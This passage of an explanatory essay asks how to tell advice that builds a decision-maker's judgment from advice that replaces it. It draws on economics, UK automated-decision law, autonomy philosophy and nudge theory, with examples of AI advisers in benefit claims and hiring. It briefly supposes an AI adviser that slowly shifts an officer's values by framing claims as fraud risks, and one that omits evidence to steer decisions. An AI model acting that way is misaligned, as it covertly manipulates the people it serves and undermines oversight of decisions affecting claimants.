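# How to tell advice that improves a person's judgment from advice that replaces it

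## The question and the four tests

An adviser gives advice on a decision that someone else, the principal, has the formal authority to make. The principal may be a patient, a minister, a judge, or a body such as a company's board. The adviser may be a doctor, a civil servant or an AI system. Good advice can improve the principal's judgment, but it can also leave the principal merely signing off on a choice the adviser has in effect already made, and the paperwork is often the same in both cases.

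Any piece of advice has two parts. The recommendation is the option the adviser favours, and the rationale is the set of considerations that support that option over the others. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated the two in an experiment. For each of eight everyday dilemmas between two values, they wrote four AI replies, pairing each recommendation with each value. In their illustration, a parent is offered a promotion that would cost time with the children. An adviser can recommend declining because children need a parent who is there, or because declining now leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. Care for the children can also support accepting, since the money will help to raise them. When the 121 participants chose whom to consult, they most often (40 percent of the time) picked the adviser that argued from the value they ranked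 higher but recommended the option the researchers had linked to the other value. The study did not measure whether such an adviser would have helped them judge.

Here, judgment means the advised person's own assessment of the case. Advice improves judgment if the person still makes the decision and either decides better or becomes better able to decide. Advice replaces judgment if its recommendation settles the choice without the person's own assessment. Some advice does neither. For example, a persuasive but bad argument can leave the decision to the person and still lead them to decide worse.

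An invented example illustrates the difference between these terms. Two officers in a benefits agency approve or refuse claims for disability benefit. An AI adviser reads the same file, recommends approval or refusal, and gives its reasons. Before seeing the recommendation, each officer records an initial judgment based on the file alone. They then see the recommendation and sign a final decision, which can go against the advice. When the adviser disagrees with Officer A, she goes back to the medical evidence and decides again for herself. Officer B treats the recommendation as settling the matter. A supervisor cannot tell from the signed forms which officer reconsidered the evidence and which deferred to the adviser.

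The setting resembles real practice. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, reports that public bodies already use automated tools in welfare eligibility checks and fraud detection. In November 2025, the government's public register of influential algorithmic tools held more than 100 entries, including a type of tool that scores claims for Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, by risk.

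### Why the right to decide does not show who decided

Economists have a pair of terms for the gap between the two officers. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and the effective control over decisions real authority. In their model a subordinate looks for a project to propose, and a superior chooses how much effort to spend on looking into the projects herself. She learns what each project is worth to her with probability *E*. The subordinate learns it with probability *e*. If she knows the payoffs, she picks her favourite project, whatever the subordinate proposes. If she does not know them and the subordinate does, she approves the proposal, because a project that she picked blind could turn out much worse. Her expected gain is

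*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the profit from her favourite project, *α* is the fraction of that profit she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to inform herself. The middle term is the rubber stamp. Take a superior who informs herself in one case out of five and a subordinate who does so in nine out of ten. She really chooses in 20 percent of cases and the subordinate in 72 percent; in the other 8 percent neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead. Her formal authority covers all of them.

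The superior in this model signs because that is the best she can do given what she knows, not because she is lazy or foolish. Aghion and Tirole expect this to happen more often when she has too many matters in her charge or too little time for each. The model also explains why a signature is poor evidence of who made the decision. An informed superior will sometimes choose the project her subordinate proposes, and her approval then looks the same as a rubber stamp.

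Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, describes a similar case from history. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister in order to hold all executive power himself. No one person could work through all the reports from the provinces, so secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each one. Only the emperor could approve a draft or write another. Approving took one stroke of his vermilion brush, but to reject a draft he had to reconstruct the reasoning and write his own reply, and in time the secretaries' drafts became the decisions. Niu finds the same difference in effort where officials now approve text that an AI system has drafted.

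According to the official Ming chronicle, which Niu quotes, the emperor approved whatever the cabinet proposed. He may have stopped judging, or he may have read the drafts and found them sound. The argument from effort is better because it gives a reason to expect approval without reading, but it describes only a tendency and cannot show whether he used his own judgment in any particular case.

*Rubber stamp errors* defends principals who almost never refuse what their agents bring them. It argues that in an organisation without rubber-stamping, nobody trusts anybody else enough to delegate real work. This may well be right, and a principal can have excellent reasons to leave a decision to someone who knows more. But that person then makes the decision, even if the principal was wise to delegate it.

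Lawyers have met the problem from the side of the person whom the decision affects. Under the British statute *Data protection and privacy*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The rule took effect on 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists what a human should do or have for the involvement to be meaningful:

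- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A person can have influence, authority and training without ever using them. Officer B has all three. Only the demands for review and for attention to the data concern what the officer does with the claim.

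Most employers told the ICO that their recruitment scoring tools only supported hiring managers' decisions, but according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence pointed to solely automated decisions. In one case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as automated, even though she clicked the button. The same manager therefore decides about some candidates and not about others, so we have to judge who decided for each decision, or at least each kind of decision, and not for the person in general. The mismatch between employers' descriptions and the evidence also counts against an inference in the regulator's own impact assessment, where ICO staff conclude from the popularity of the label "decision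 support" that many systems retain human involvement.

The German agency SCHUFA computes credit scores, and banks grant or refuse the loans. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union had already held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides. The judges relied on the German court's account that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost every case, according to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023). That is a sensible ground for protecting borrowers. But it shares the Ming chronicle's weakness as evidence of who decided, because a lender who studied every application and agreed with the scores would also refuse almost everyone with an insufficient score.

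*Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) argues for building AI systems that follow the intent of their instructions and report truthfully on what they do, but it warns that the humans who oversee high-stakes uses must not become "rubber stamps" to AI decisions. Suppose such a system follows both the letter and the spirit of a minister's order. If the minister gave the order because an AI adviser had drafted it and the draft looked fine, the system has obeyed, but the order is the minister's own only in a formal sense. An order is a person's own to the extent that their judgment is behind it, and making the system more obedient can't supply that judgment.

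### Who decided, and who can decide next time

The question "Did the advice help her judge?" conflates who made this decision with whether the principal is a better judge afterwards.

Authorship is the question of who made the decision. *Self++* (2026), a design framework for AI assistance in extended reality, uses the word in this sense. Under this framework, the adviser should offer evidence and let the user compare possible futures, instead of giving a single best answer, so that the user "remains the author of the decision". The framework sets this goal for designers but gives them no way to check whether they have reached it. Philosophers who write about autonomy disagree over what makes a choice a person's own. For now, we can call the principal the author if her own assessment of the case settled the choice. Authorship concerns a decision already made, while competence concerns future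 cases, including those in which the adviser is absent or wrong.

The two can come apart in both directions, and all four combinations occur.

*A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) contrasts autopilot with the heads-up display, a transparent screen that lays flight data over the pilot's view. Pilots' skills decay under autopilot. A pilot who lands in fog with a heads-up display still makes the decisions and flies the whole landing by hand, and she gains expertise while doing it.

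In another example from Autor and Manyika, an oncologist asks a model to flag every recorded case of a rare mutation and then designs the treatment herself. The decision is hers, and the search may improve it, but she could easily be no better prepared to treat the next patient if the model is unavailable.

An apprentice cabinetmaker at first uses whichever joint the master points to without knowing why, so the master is making the decision. After some months of this, the apprentice starts to see which joint suits which load and can choose alone.

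A hiring manager who glances at a red score and clicks "reject" hasn't judged the candidate herself or learned anything about choosing candidates.

The apprentice is a difficult case because the master's advice replaces the apprentice's judgment today but builds it for later. Whether that is acceptable depends on who bears the consequences of today's decision. A workshop can tolerate a few hundred joints that the apprentice did not choose. But if a new benefits officer learned the job by copying an AI adviser, each claimant along the way would get a decision that no officer had made, and the officer's later skill would not remedy that.

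### Why better outcomes settle neither question

It is tempting to skip all this and look at results. If decisions improve once the adviser arrives, surely the advice has improved judgment? A little arithmetic shows why not. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) contains a formula for the accuracy of a person who first judges alone and then sees an AI system's answer. Let the person alone be right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, independently of each other. When the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, the person accepts the correction with probability *r*. When the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, the person gives way with probability *w*. Final accuracy is then

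*pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*q·r*

The three terms cover the cases in which both start out right, the person rightly holds firm, and the person rightly gives way. If someone always gives way, *r* and *w* both equal 1, so the middle term is zero and the other two add up to *q*, the accuracy of the AI alone. A person who is right 70 percent of the time alone can therefore reach 90 percent by copying an AI that is right 90 percent of the time. A colleague of equal skill who weighs each disagreement, and accepts 70 percent of the good corrections and 30 percent of the bad ones, reaches just under 87 percent, which is less than the person who has stopped judging.

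Poor results also don't show whether advice has replaced a person's judgment. Autor and Manyika describe an experiment in which radiologists used a diagnostic tool that outperformed two-thirds of them, yet on average they did no better with it. They often overrode the tool when it was confident and deferred to it when it was unsure. Those who overrode it were certainly making their own decisions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation of how assistance can fail to help. It defines the benefit of AI assistance as the value of the information the AI adds, minus a penalty for how badly the person uses it. For example, a doctor might count the same evidence twice by reading a test result and then treating an AI recommendation based on that result as independent confirmation. If the doctor's and the AI's information overlaps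 enough, the penalty outweighs the gain, and even a conscientious doctor makes worse decisions with an informative AI than without it.

Both pieces of mathematics concern results with the adviser present, so they cannot measure a person's own competence. If an agency's decisions improve every year, the officers may have learned something, or the supplier may have shipped a better model.

### Four candidate tests

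What is left is to look at the principal's part in the decision more directly. There are four main ways to try.

1. Can the principal reconstruct the rationale? With the adviser's text out of sight, the officer should be able to explain why this claim succeeds, and what in the file counted for and against it.
2. Would the principal have chosen otherwise? This test compares the actual decision with the one the officer would have made without the advice, or if the adviser had recommended the opposite.
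3. Did the principal consider the rejected options? An officer who refuses a claim should have given real thought to the case for approving it.
4. Can the principal detect the adviser's errors? A supervisor can slip in a planted error, a recommendation that is wrong on purpose, and see whether the officer rejects it.

The tests of rationale, alternative choice and rejected options are mostly tests of authorship, because they check a past decision for signs of the officer's own assessment. Error detection also tests competence, since an officer who spots a wrong recommendation must have some grasp of what a right one would be. But spotting a wrong recommendation is a narrower skill than deciding a claim with no recommendation on the screen.

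## What it takes for a choice to be one's own

An assessor using any of the four tests looks for signs that a principal's own assessment settled the choice, and so first needs a view about what makes an assessment the principal's own. Philosophers have offered three main kinds of answer. According to hierarchical theories, a choice is a person's own if she endorses, on reflection, the motive she acts on. According to reasons-responsive theories, it is her own if the process that produced it would have responded to different reasons. According to historical theories, she must also have acquired the attitudes behind the choice in a way she would not reject.

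One claim at the benefits agency shows where these answers differ. A warehouse worker claims disability benefit for a back injury. His GP writes that he cannot stand for more than twenty minutes. An assessor who watched him cross a room without apparent pain thinks he can work. The AI adviser recommends refusing the claim, and three officers refuse it.

Hanna does not open the file. She has compared the adviser's past recommendations with the results of appeals, concluded that it judges claims better than she does, and decided to follow it. She is glad to be an officer who keeps her hunches out of the job.

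Tom reads the adviser's reasons but not the file. He learns from those reasons what the assessor saw, thinks it is a good reason to refuse, and refuses because of it.

Ines reads everything, finds the evidence evenly balanced, and refuses the claim because she thinks paying a false claim is worse than turning down a true one. Four years ago she thought the opposite. Her view changed while she worked with an adviser that presented every doubtful claim as a fraud risk.

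### Endorsing the motive

Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known hierarchical theory in 1971. It starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want that craving not to make her smoke. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act. A person who wants a particular desire to be her will has a "second-order volition".

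Frankfurt illustrates this with three drug addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The first hates it, fights it and always loses, so the desire that moves him is not the one he wants to be moved by. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which of his desires wins. The third is a willing addict, who is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it began to fade. He would take the drug whether or not he wanted the craving to win, yet Frankfurt holds that he takes it freely, because he has made the desire his own.

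Hanna resembles the willing addict. She wants the recommendation to move her, and it does, so by this standard the refusal is hers. The standard does distinguish her from some other officers who defer. A colleague who clicks "agree" without caring why is closer to the wanton, and one who resents a quota that leaves no time for reading is closer to the addict who fights the addiction. But Tom and Ines also approve of how they decide, so all three refusals count as the officers' own. A supervisor who asked only about endorsement would learn that Hanna is content to defer, but not whether she assessed the claim.

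The theory also has an internal problem. A second-order volition is just one more desire, and a person might care as little about it as the wanton cares about his craving. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, that one needs backing too, and so on forever. Frankfurt replied that a decisive commitment ends the series. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work can properly refuse to consider whether he wants to want that. Critics found this arbitrary, because a desire gains no special authority if decisiveness only means refusing to ask further. And if commitment does have special authority, the commitment makes the choice his, and the theory no longer needs the ranking of desires. Critics also noticed that people who deliberate mostly ask what is worth doing, not which of their desires to act on. That seems right about benefits officers,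 who ask whether the man qualifies.

*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) sorts hierarchical theories into two groups by their response to this regress. Structural theorists, Frankfurt among them, look for the right arrangement among a person's attitudes, while procedural theorists look at how she came to endorse them. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) holds that a person is autonomous only if she identifies with the influences that motivate her and the process of identifying meets certain constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes a later wording of the constraint, that nothing may influence the process so as to make it "in some way alien to the individual". Vice argues that a person can satisfy both of Dworkin's conditions and still lack autonomy. The wording also doesn't explain what makes an influence alien, which is much of what we wanted to know.

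The constraint still matters in Hanna's case. She came to like deferring by checking the adviser's record, but she could instead have come to like it because her agency punished officers who did not defer. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes similar pressure in medicine. NarxCare is an AI system that predicts whether a patient who requests opioids may be addicted to them. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises are labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences. A doctor who came to accept the system under that threat might sincerely endorse following it. Dworkin's theory, unlike Frankfurt's, gives a reason to discount her endorsement.

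### Responding to reasons

In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza look at the process behind an action instead of the person's attitude to it. They argue that a person has the kind of control that moral responsibility requires if her action comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. By a mechanism they mean the kind of process that leads to the action, such as ordinary practical reasoning.

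Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, spell out the definition. The mechanism must be regularly receptive to reasons. This means there are possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the person recognises a sufficient reason to act differently, and these situations form an understandable pattern. The mechanism must also be at least weakly reactive, meaning that in at least one such situation she acts differently because of that reason. Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50 but would have seen a price of $5 million as a reason not to buy. If she wouldn't see a price of $6 million as a reason too, and can't explain the difference, the pattern makes no sense and she isn't regularly receptive.

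Ines meets these conditions easily. If the file had contained a scan of a fractured spine, she would have seen a reason to approve the claim and approved it.

Tom is harder to classify. If the adviser had told him about a scan, he would have responded to it as well as Ines would have. But suppose the assessor examined the man a week before his second fall, and the adviser left out the date. Tom would recognise almost any reason the adviser passed on, but the way he works, he cannot discover the best reason to approve the claim.

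Todd and Tognazzini give a similar counterexample. Tony slaps someone to amuse a friend. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot see this about his victim's pain. His receptivity looks regular enough to meet the definition, yet it seems unfair to blame him, because he could not have recognised the reason not to slap this person. Fischer and Ravizza could answer that such a gap makes the whole pattern unintelligible, but then they would have to excuse Tony for slapping anybody else, even though he sees why he should not. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that an adequate theory must at least require that the person can recognise the sufficient reason actually present. With that addition, Tom's refusal is his own only if he could have noticed what mattered about this claim, including what the adviser left out.

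The condition on reactivity is also very easy to meet. Alfred Mele objected to it with the case of Fred, an agoraphobic who has not left his house in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. Fred would have gone out if the house had been on fire, so he counts as weakly reactive. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is responsible for staying at home, though not necessarily to blame for it. Such a weak condition may be enough to separate responsible people from those with irresistible urges or manipulated brains, which is their purpose, but it is far too weak for judging advice. An officer who would override the adviser only if it recommended paying a dead man would meet the condition, even though she is not assessing claims.

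How responsive Hanna's mechanism is depends on whether it includes the adviser. If it does, it is probably very responsive, since different medical evidence would produce a different recommendation and she would follow that one instead. If the mechanism is only what she does with the recommendation, it barely responds to the medical evidence, and her file could show a fractured spine without her knowing.

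Fischer and Ravizza concede in *Replies* that they have no worked-out theory of how to tell one mechanism from another. They rely on what seems natural and ask readers to check that they do so consistently. In *Taking Responsibility*, a chapter of the 1998 book, they argue that for a mechanism to be a person's own, the person must at some point have taken responsibility for it. Fischer (2006) explains in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* that people take responsibility for certain mechanisms in the course of a moral education, by coming to believe that their choices make a difference to the world and that others can fairly react to them on that basis, for example with resentment. Hanna may well have taken responsibility for deciding by recommendation if she thinks that she answers for every refusal she signs, but probably has not if she thinks that the computer refuses people and she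 only does the typing.

But a person can be responsible for relying on an adviser without having assessed the claim, so Hanna can be fully answerable for a refusal she never judged on its merits. An assessor who uses this theory to find out who decided should therefore leave the adviser out of the mechanism, hold the recommendation fixed, and ask whether a different file would have changed the officer's decision.

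Applied too strictly, that rule would condemn everyone, including Ines, who took the assessor's word for how the man crossed the room. Officers have always relied on findings that other people gather, and it makes little difference whether a colleague or an AI system passes them on. The officer must still weigh the findings and have enough contact with the evidence to notice when something is missing. Tom does weigh what he receives, but he falls short because the adviser alone determines what reaches him.

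### Where the attitudes came from

Ines endorses her motive and responds to reasons, so she meets both Frankfurt's conditions and the stricter one from Todd and Tognazzini. The problem seems to be how she came to her view of doubtful claims.

In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza consider a more drastic change. Mary has always strongly supported a woman's right to choose abortion. Without her knowledge, a surgeon implants a complete set of anti-abortion preferences, including second-order ones, and the new set is suitably responsive to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza think Mary's resulting choices are not her own, at least until she takes responsibility for the mechanism that now produces them, perhaps after she learns about the surgery and accepts the result. Michael Bratman, to whom they were replying, was less sure. He thought the surgeon would deserve moral criticism but might still have produced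 a responsible agent. Fischer and Ravizza admit that intuitions about such cases are unstable and that they find it hard to argue for theirs.

Mele compared psychological twins, two people with the same values, one of whom acquired them over years of ordinary life and the other through brainwashing. If only one of them is autonomous, the difference must lie in how they acquired their values, because they are now psychologically alike.

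John Christman turned this thought into a set of conditions. As Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, explains, he started from the hierarchical theories of Frankfurt and Dworkin and added the process by which a person acquires her beliefs and desires. Under the conditions in Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
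- her lack of resistance does not come from factors that inhibit self-reflection;
- her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Replying to Mele in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) acknowledged that the focus on desires was too narrow. The conditions extend naturally to values like Ines's. Suppose that in her second year a colleague had shown her a chart of how her decisions on doubtful claims were drifting, next to samples of the adviser's wording. If she would have been appalled, then by Christman's standard neither her present view nor a refusal that depends on it is her own. The view is her own if she would have said that the fraud cases had taught her something. Hanna and Tom are more likely to meet this standard. Hanna came to trust the adviser by checking its record, and she would hardly object to that.

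Parents and teachers shape children's values for years without asking them first. If that is compatible with autonomy, why would four years with an AI adviser be any worse? Christman accepts that nobody forms their values alone. His conditions exclude an influence only if the person would have resisted it had she seen it at work, and most people can think about how their parents taught them honesty without wishing to undo it. Mele instead rules out influence that bypasses a person's capacities for controlling her own mental life. On his view, years of argument with a stubborn colleague could change Ines's values more than the adviser did and still leave them her own, provided that she had the chance to answer back.

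These replies work better for upbringing than for Ines's case. Slow influence can change how a person reflects as well as the values she reflects on. If Ines is shown the chart today, she may well approve of the drift, because she now sees doubtful claims the way the adviser presented them. Christman's first condition depends on how she would have reacted while the change was under way, which nobody can now observe. Christman's later *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* takes up the related difficulty that most people may lack the self-knowledge that reflective endorsement requires. An assessor who simply asks Ines whether her values are her own should not put much weight on her answer.

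### Autonomy in one field of skill

So far the question has been about single choices, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that "autonomy" can also describe a whole person or only her relation to one trait or motive. Some addicted smokers, for instance, are autonomous people in general but not about smoking. Between these levels, Buijsman and colleagues study domain-specific autonomy, the capacity for self-governed action within a particular field of skill or expertise. They divide it into skilled competence and authentic values.

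Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgments in the field. For someone who works with an adviser, it includes knowing when to rely on the adviser and when to stop and check. Most tools make this fairly easy. For example, a radiologist who sees that a patient isn't holding their breath in the MRI scanner can pause the scan. AI systems usually give no comparable sign that they are failing. Buijsman and colleagues argue that this reduces users' autonomy as well as their accuracy, because people who cannot tell good output from bad cannot track whether their decisions serve their own aims. They add that as people come to rely on the system, they can gradually lose both the skill to decide alone and the confidence to overrule it.

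Buijsman and colleagues suggest giving users the missing warnings. A system could alert them when a case is unlike those in its training data, or point out facts it cannot take into account. NarxCare, for example, screens a person's whole record of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet, so a supporting tool might highlight prescriptions from vets. Buijsman and colleagues concede that evidence that such warnings help is still lacking. Their other main proposal is to give the human a separate job. In one Swedish study of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system each read the scans independently, and a patient went on to further tests if either of them flagged a possible cancer. The AI system cannot replace the radiologist's judgment because she never consults it, but this arrangement mostly avoids the question of how a system could advise her without replacing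 her judgment.

Buijsman and colleagues distinguish acting against one's values from losing them. A hiring manager who is committed to fairness acts against a value she still holds if she uses a biased filter to cut 250 applicants to a handful. In Ines's case, the value itself has changed. They propose a minimal condition for such changes, which is that the person must in principle be able to become aware of the change, since otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits her central commitments. They cite experiments in which users took on a system's slant, mostly without noticing. Their condition is easier to apply than Christman's, because an agency can find out whether Ines knows that her view has changed. But it is only a necessary condition, since she might know and still have been manipulated.

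Not every loss of autonomy is bad. A programmer who uses a coding assistant for years may become worse at writing code alone, yet produce better software with the assistant than she ever did without it. Buijsman and colleagues find it acceptable for people to give up autonomy in one task and gain it in pursuing their higher-level goals. They think losing control over decisions or values is much more problematic than losing the ability to code or do mental arithmetic. People can regain lost skills, they argue, perhaps sometimes just by taking the AI system away. A change of values is harder to detect and much harder to repair, and the new values may get in the way of recovering the old ones. The programmer can also still check whether the assistant serves her goals, which she couldn't do if she had let it set those goals too.

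This gives Hanna her best defence. Perhaps she follows the adviser on routine claims so that she can spend more time on the difficult ones, and this makes her a more capable and independent caseworker. Delegating is then her own decision, and possibly a wise one. But the routine refusals are still the adviser's decisions, so if the warehouse worker was entitled to an officer's judgment, he did not get it.

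### Which theory each test relies on

The right standard depends on why someone is asking. A claimant who is owed an official's assessment mainly needs the official to have responded to the reasons in the case. For a patient who has to live with the chosen treatment, it matters more that the values behind the choice are her own, so endorsement and history count for more. The four tests cover some of these standards more fully than others.

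Asking the officer to explain the rationale tests her receptivity. If she can say what in the file counted for and against the claim, she has recognised the reasons. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, recognising a reason is different from acting on it, so she could pass this test and still sign whatever the adviser recommends.

Asking whether the principal would have chosen otherwise also covers reactivity, because both halves of reasons-responsiveness concern what a person would do if things were different. The question needs care because Frankfurt, as Greenspan recounts, described cases in which someone acts for his own reasons although, unknown to him, a standby cause would have produced the same act anyway. So an assessor needs to know how the officer's actual way of deciding would have responded if things had been different, rather than whether the outcome could have changed.

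The test of rejected options is closest to the reflection that hierarchical theorists have in mind, except that the officer reflects on the options rather than on her own motives. The test again relies mainly on receptivity, since someone who has seriously considered approving a claim has looked for sufficient reason to approve it.

Planting an error in the recommendation is the strictest test. The officer has to recognise a sufficient reason against the recommendation in the case in front of her, and then act on it. Todd and Tognazzini wanted to add the first of these requirements to the theory. Catching the error also takes the skilled competence that Buijsman and colleagues describe.

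All four tests depend on reasons-responsiveness. Hanna would fail them on a claim like this one, even if she sincerely endorses deferring, and that is the right result if the question is who assessed the claim. Ines could pass all four, so the agency would need a record of how she treated doubtful claims before she began working with the adviser to find out what has happened to her.

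## Steering people versus building their competence

A supervisor could have caught the change in Ines much earlier by reading the adviser's reports. The adviser presented every doubtful claim as a fraud risk, and anyone who read fifty of the reports would have noticed. Testing officers takes up their time and finds a problem only after the advice has affected them, so it makes sense to inspect the advice first. But inspection can only show how the advice is likely to affect people in general. Hanna, for example, will defer to any adviser that gives her a recommendation, however well designed it is.

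Since 2008, behavioural scientists have argued about how to sort such influences, mostly in public policy on pensions, diet and medical screening. They mainly distinguish nudges, which steer behaviour, from boosts, which build competence.

### Nudges and boosts

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defined a nudge as any feature of how options are presented (the "choice architecture") that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid.

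*Nudging and Boosting Financial Decisions* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2019) uses a pension scheme called Save More Tomorrow to explain how a nudge works. Employees commit now to putting part of each future pay rise into their pension, unless they opt out. People find it easier to give up next year's money than today's. Contributions go up only when pay does, so take-home pay may never fall and nobody feels a loss. Inertia then keeps people in the scheme. They end up with more money but understand saving no better than before.

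A boost targets people's competences instead of their immediate behaviour. In one of Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's examples, researchers in the Dominican Republic taught owners of very small businesses to keep business and household money in separate drawers, and to move cash between them only with a written IOU. At the end of the month, the owners could work out their profit by counting what was in the business drawer. Owners taught this method became more likely to keep accounts, while a standard accounting course made no significant difference.

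Suppose the benefits agency's officers refuse too many honest claimants because they treat a flag from the fraud-detection tool as near proof. Out of 1,000 claims, 10 are fraudulent. The tool flags 9 of those and 50 of the 990 honest ones, so only 9 of the 59 flagged claims, about 15 percent, are fraudulent. The agency could nudge its officers by ticking "approve" in advance on the form for flagged claims, or boost them by teaching them to work out such counts themselves.

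The ticked box steers the officers' decisions through their tendency to leave things as they find them, without changing that tendency. The training teaches them to read flags, and their decisions change because they understand flags better.

The box can influence an officer who never notices it, and one who does notice may not realise how much it influences her. Training works only if she knows what it is for, does the exercises and later chooses to use what she learned. Because boosts need this cooperation, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff conclude that they respect autonomy more than nudges do, especially nudges that bypass deliberation. They admit that the argument is weaker if the training is compulsory.

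### What remains when the intervention stops

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also suggest telling a nudge from a boost by removing the intervention and keeping everything else the same. If people go back to their old behaviour, it was probably a nudge. If the new behaviour lasts, it was more likely a boost. Once the agency leaves the box blank again, refusals of flagged claims should go back up. For training, they cite a 2001 study in which Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer used a computer tutorial to teach people to turn probabilities into frequencies. Performance had not dropped 15 weeks later.

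The rule doesn't work well for short-term boosts. In the 1990s, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and others gave people statistical problems stated as frequencies instead of probabilities, without teaching them anything. Students, patients, doctors and lawyers all reasoned better, but only on those problems. The agency could do the same by printing "9 in 59 claims with this flag are fraudulent" beside each flag. An officer who thinks about that line judges today's claim better, and the judgment is her own. But if the agency deletes the line, she goes back to her old mistakes, just as she would without the ticked box.

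Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that short-term boosts largely overlap with what Sunstein calls educative nudges, such as warnings and reminders. They apply their rule only to long-term boosts and non-educative nudges. This is consistent, but it leaves out a great deal of advice, because most of an adviser's warnings concern one claim and have no further purpose.

Habits cause the opposite problem. A nudge that acts on someone repeatedly can leave a routine that outlasts it, and Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say that such a nudge has become a boost. This seems too generous. If the officers go on approving flagged claims out of habit for a year after the box goes blank, they have only learned to click "approve", and they will approve the nine frauds as readily as the fifty honest claims. Ines's suspicion would probably also persist without her adviser, but we wouldn't call it a competence.

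Lasting behaviour shows that something in the person has changed, but the change may be a habit rather than a skill. To tell which, a supervisor needs cases where the habit leads to one choice and the evidence supports another. Experiments in which people lose an AI aid and then face new problems come closer to this than a before-and-after comparison of behaviour.

### When the adviser chooses the evidence

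An adviser can also shape a decision without recommending anything, by choosing what the principal sees. In 1991, the philosopher Alvin Goldman coined the term "epistemic paternalism" for cases where someone who controls information substitutes their own judgment for the audience's to help the audience reach the truth. His main example was the American rules of evidence. Judges often keep a defendant's earlier convictions from the jury, even though they may be relevant, because jurors tend to give them too much weight.

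Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended the practice in a 2013 book and defined it more strictly. By his definition, it interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, without consulting them, in order to make them better off as inquirers, for example by making their beliefs more accurate.

These conditions help to classify an adviser's omissions. Suppose the AI adviser cuts a 300-page claim file down to two pages. If it leaves out a neighbour's anonymous letter because its developers found that officers overreact to such letters, and nobody tells the officers, the omission is epistemic paternalism. If it leaves out the date of a medical examination because it failed to identify the date as relevant, as in Tom's case, the omission is a mistake. If it drops evidence so that more claims fail, it is steering officers towards someone else's goal. And if the agency consulted the officers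 and they agreed never to see anonymous letters, leaving the letter out is not paternalism by Ahlstrom-Vij's definition.

The case for leaving out the letter is that more evidence doesn't always produce better judgment. If officers consistently misread a piece of evidence, they will be right more often without it. Ahlstrom-Vij adds that people can't be relied on to ask for such help. Most of us are overconfident, so an officer who overreacts to anonymous letters will usually believe she handles them well and turn down an offer to screen them out.

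One reply is that some officers do handle them well and so lose useful evidence. Ahlstrom-Vij would therefore allow the practice only if the evidence makes it highly likely that some people end up better off as inquirers and nobody ends up worse off. An adviser that serves hundreds of different officers will rarely meet that standard.

Withholding the letter also fails to build the officer's competence. She still assesses the rest of the claim herself, perhaps more accurately, but she doesn't learn to discount anonymous letters and will overreact as before when one arrives by post. This is tolerable in court because most jurors serve only once, but a benefits officer decides claims for years.

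Courts also exclude evidence under public rules, which lawyers for both sides can argue about before a judge. An AI summary usually doesn't show what it left out. The agency could answer much of the objection by publishing the adviser's rules for omitting information and giving officers a link to the full file, though an officer with many claims to decide and little time may never open it.

### Is steering always worse?

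Not everyone accepts that nudges bypass judgment, or that boosts are better because they avoid this. Yashar Saghai argued in 2013 that an influence counts as a nudge only if the person can easily resist it. She must be able to notice the pressure and hold back the impulse it triggers, and her circumstances must not make either hard. A formal right to choose otherwise is not enough. An officer who has six minutes per claim and must write a page of reasons to change the ticked box cannot easily resist its influence, just as the Ming emperor could not easily resist his secretaries' drafts.

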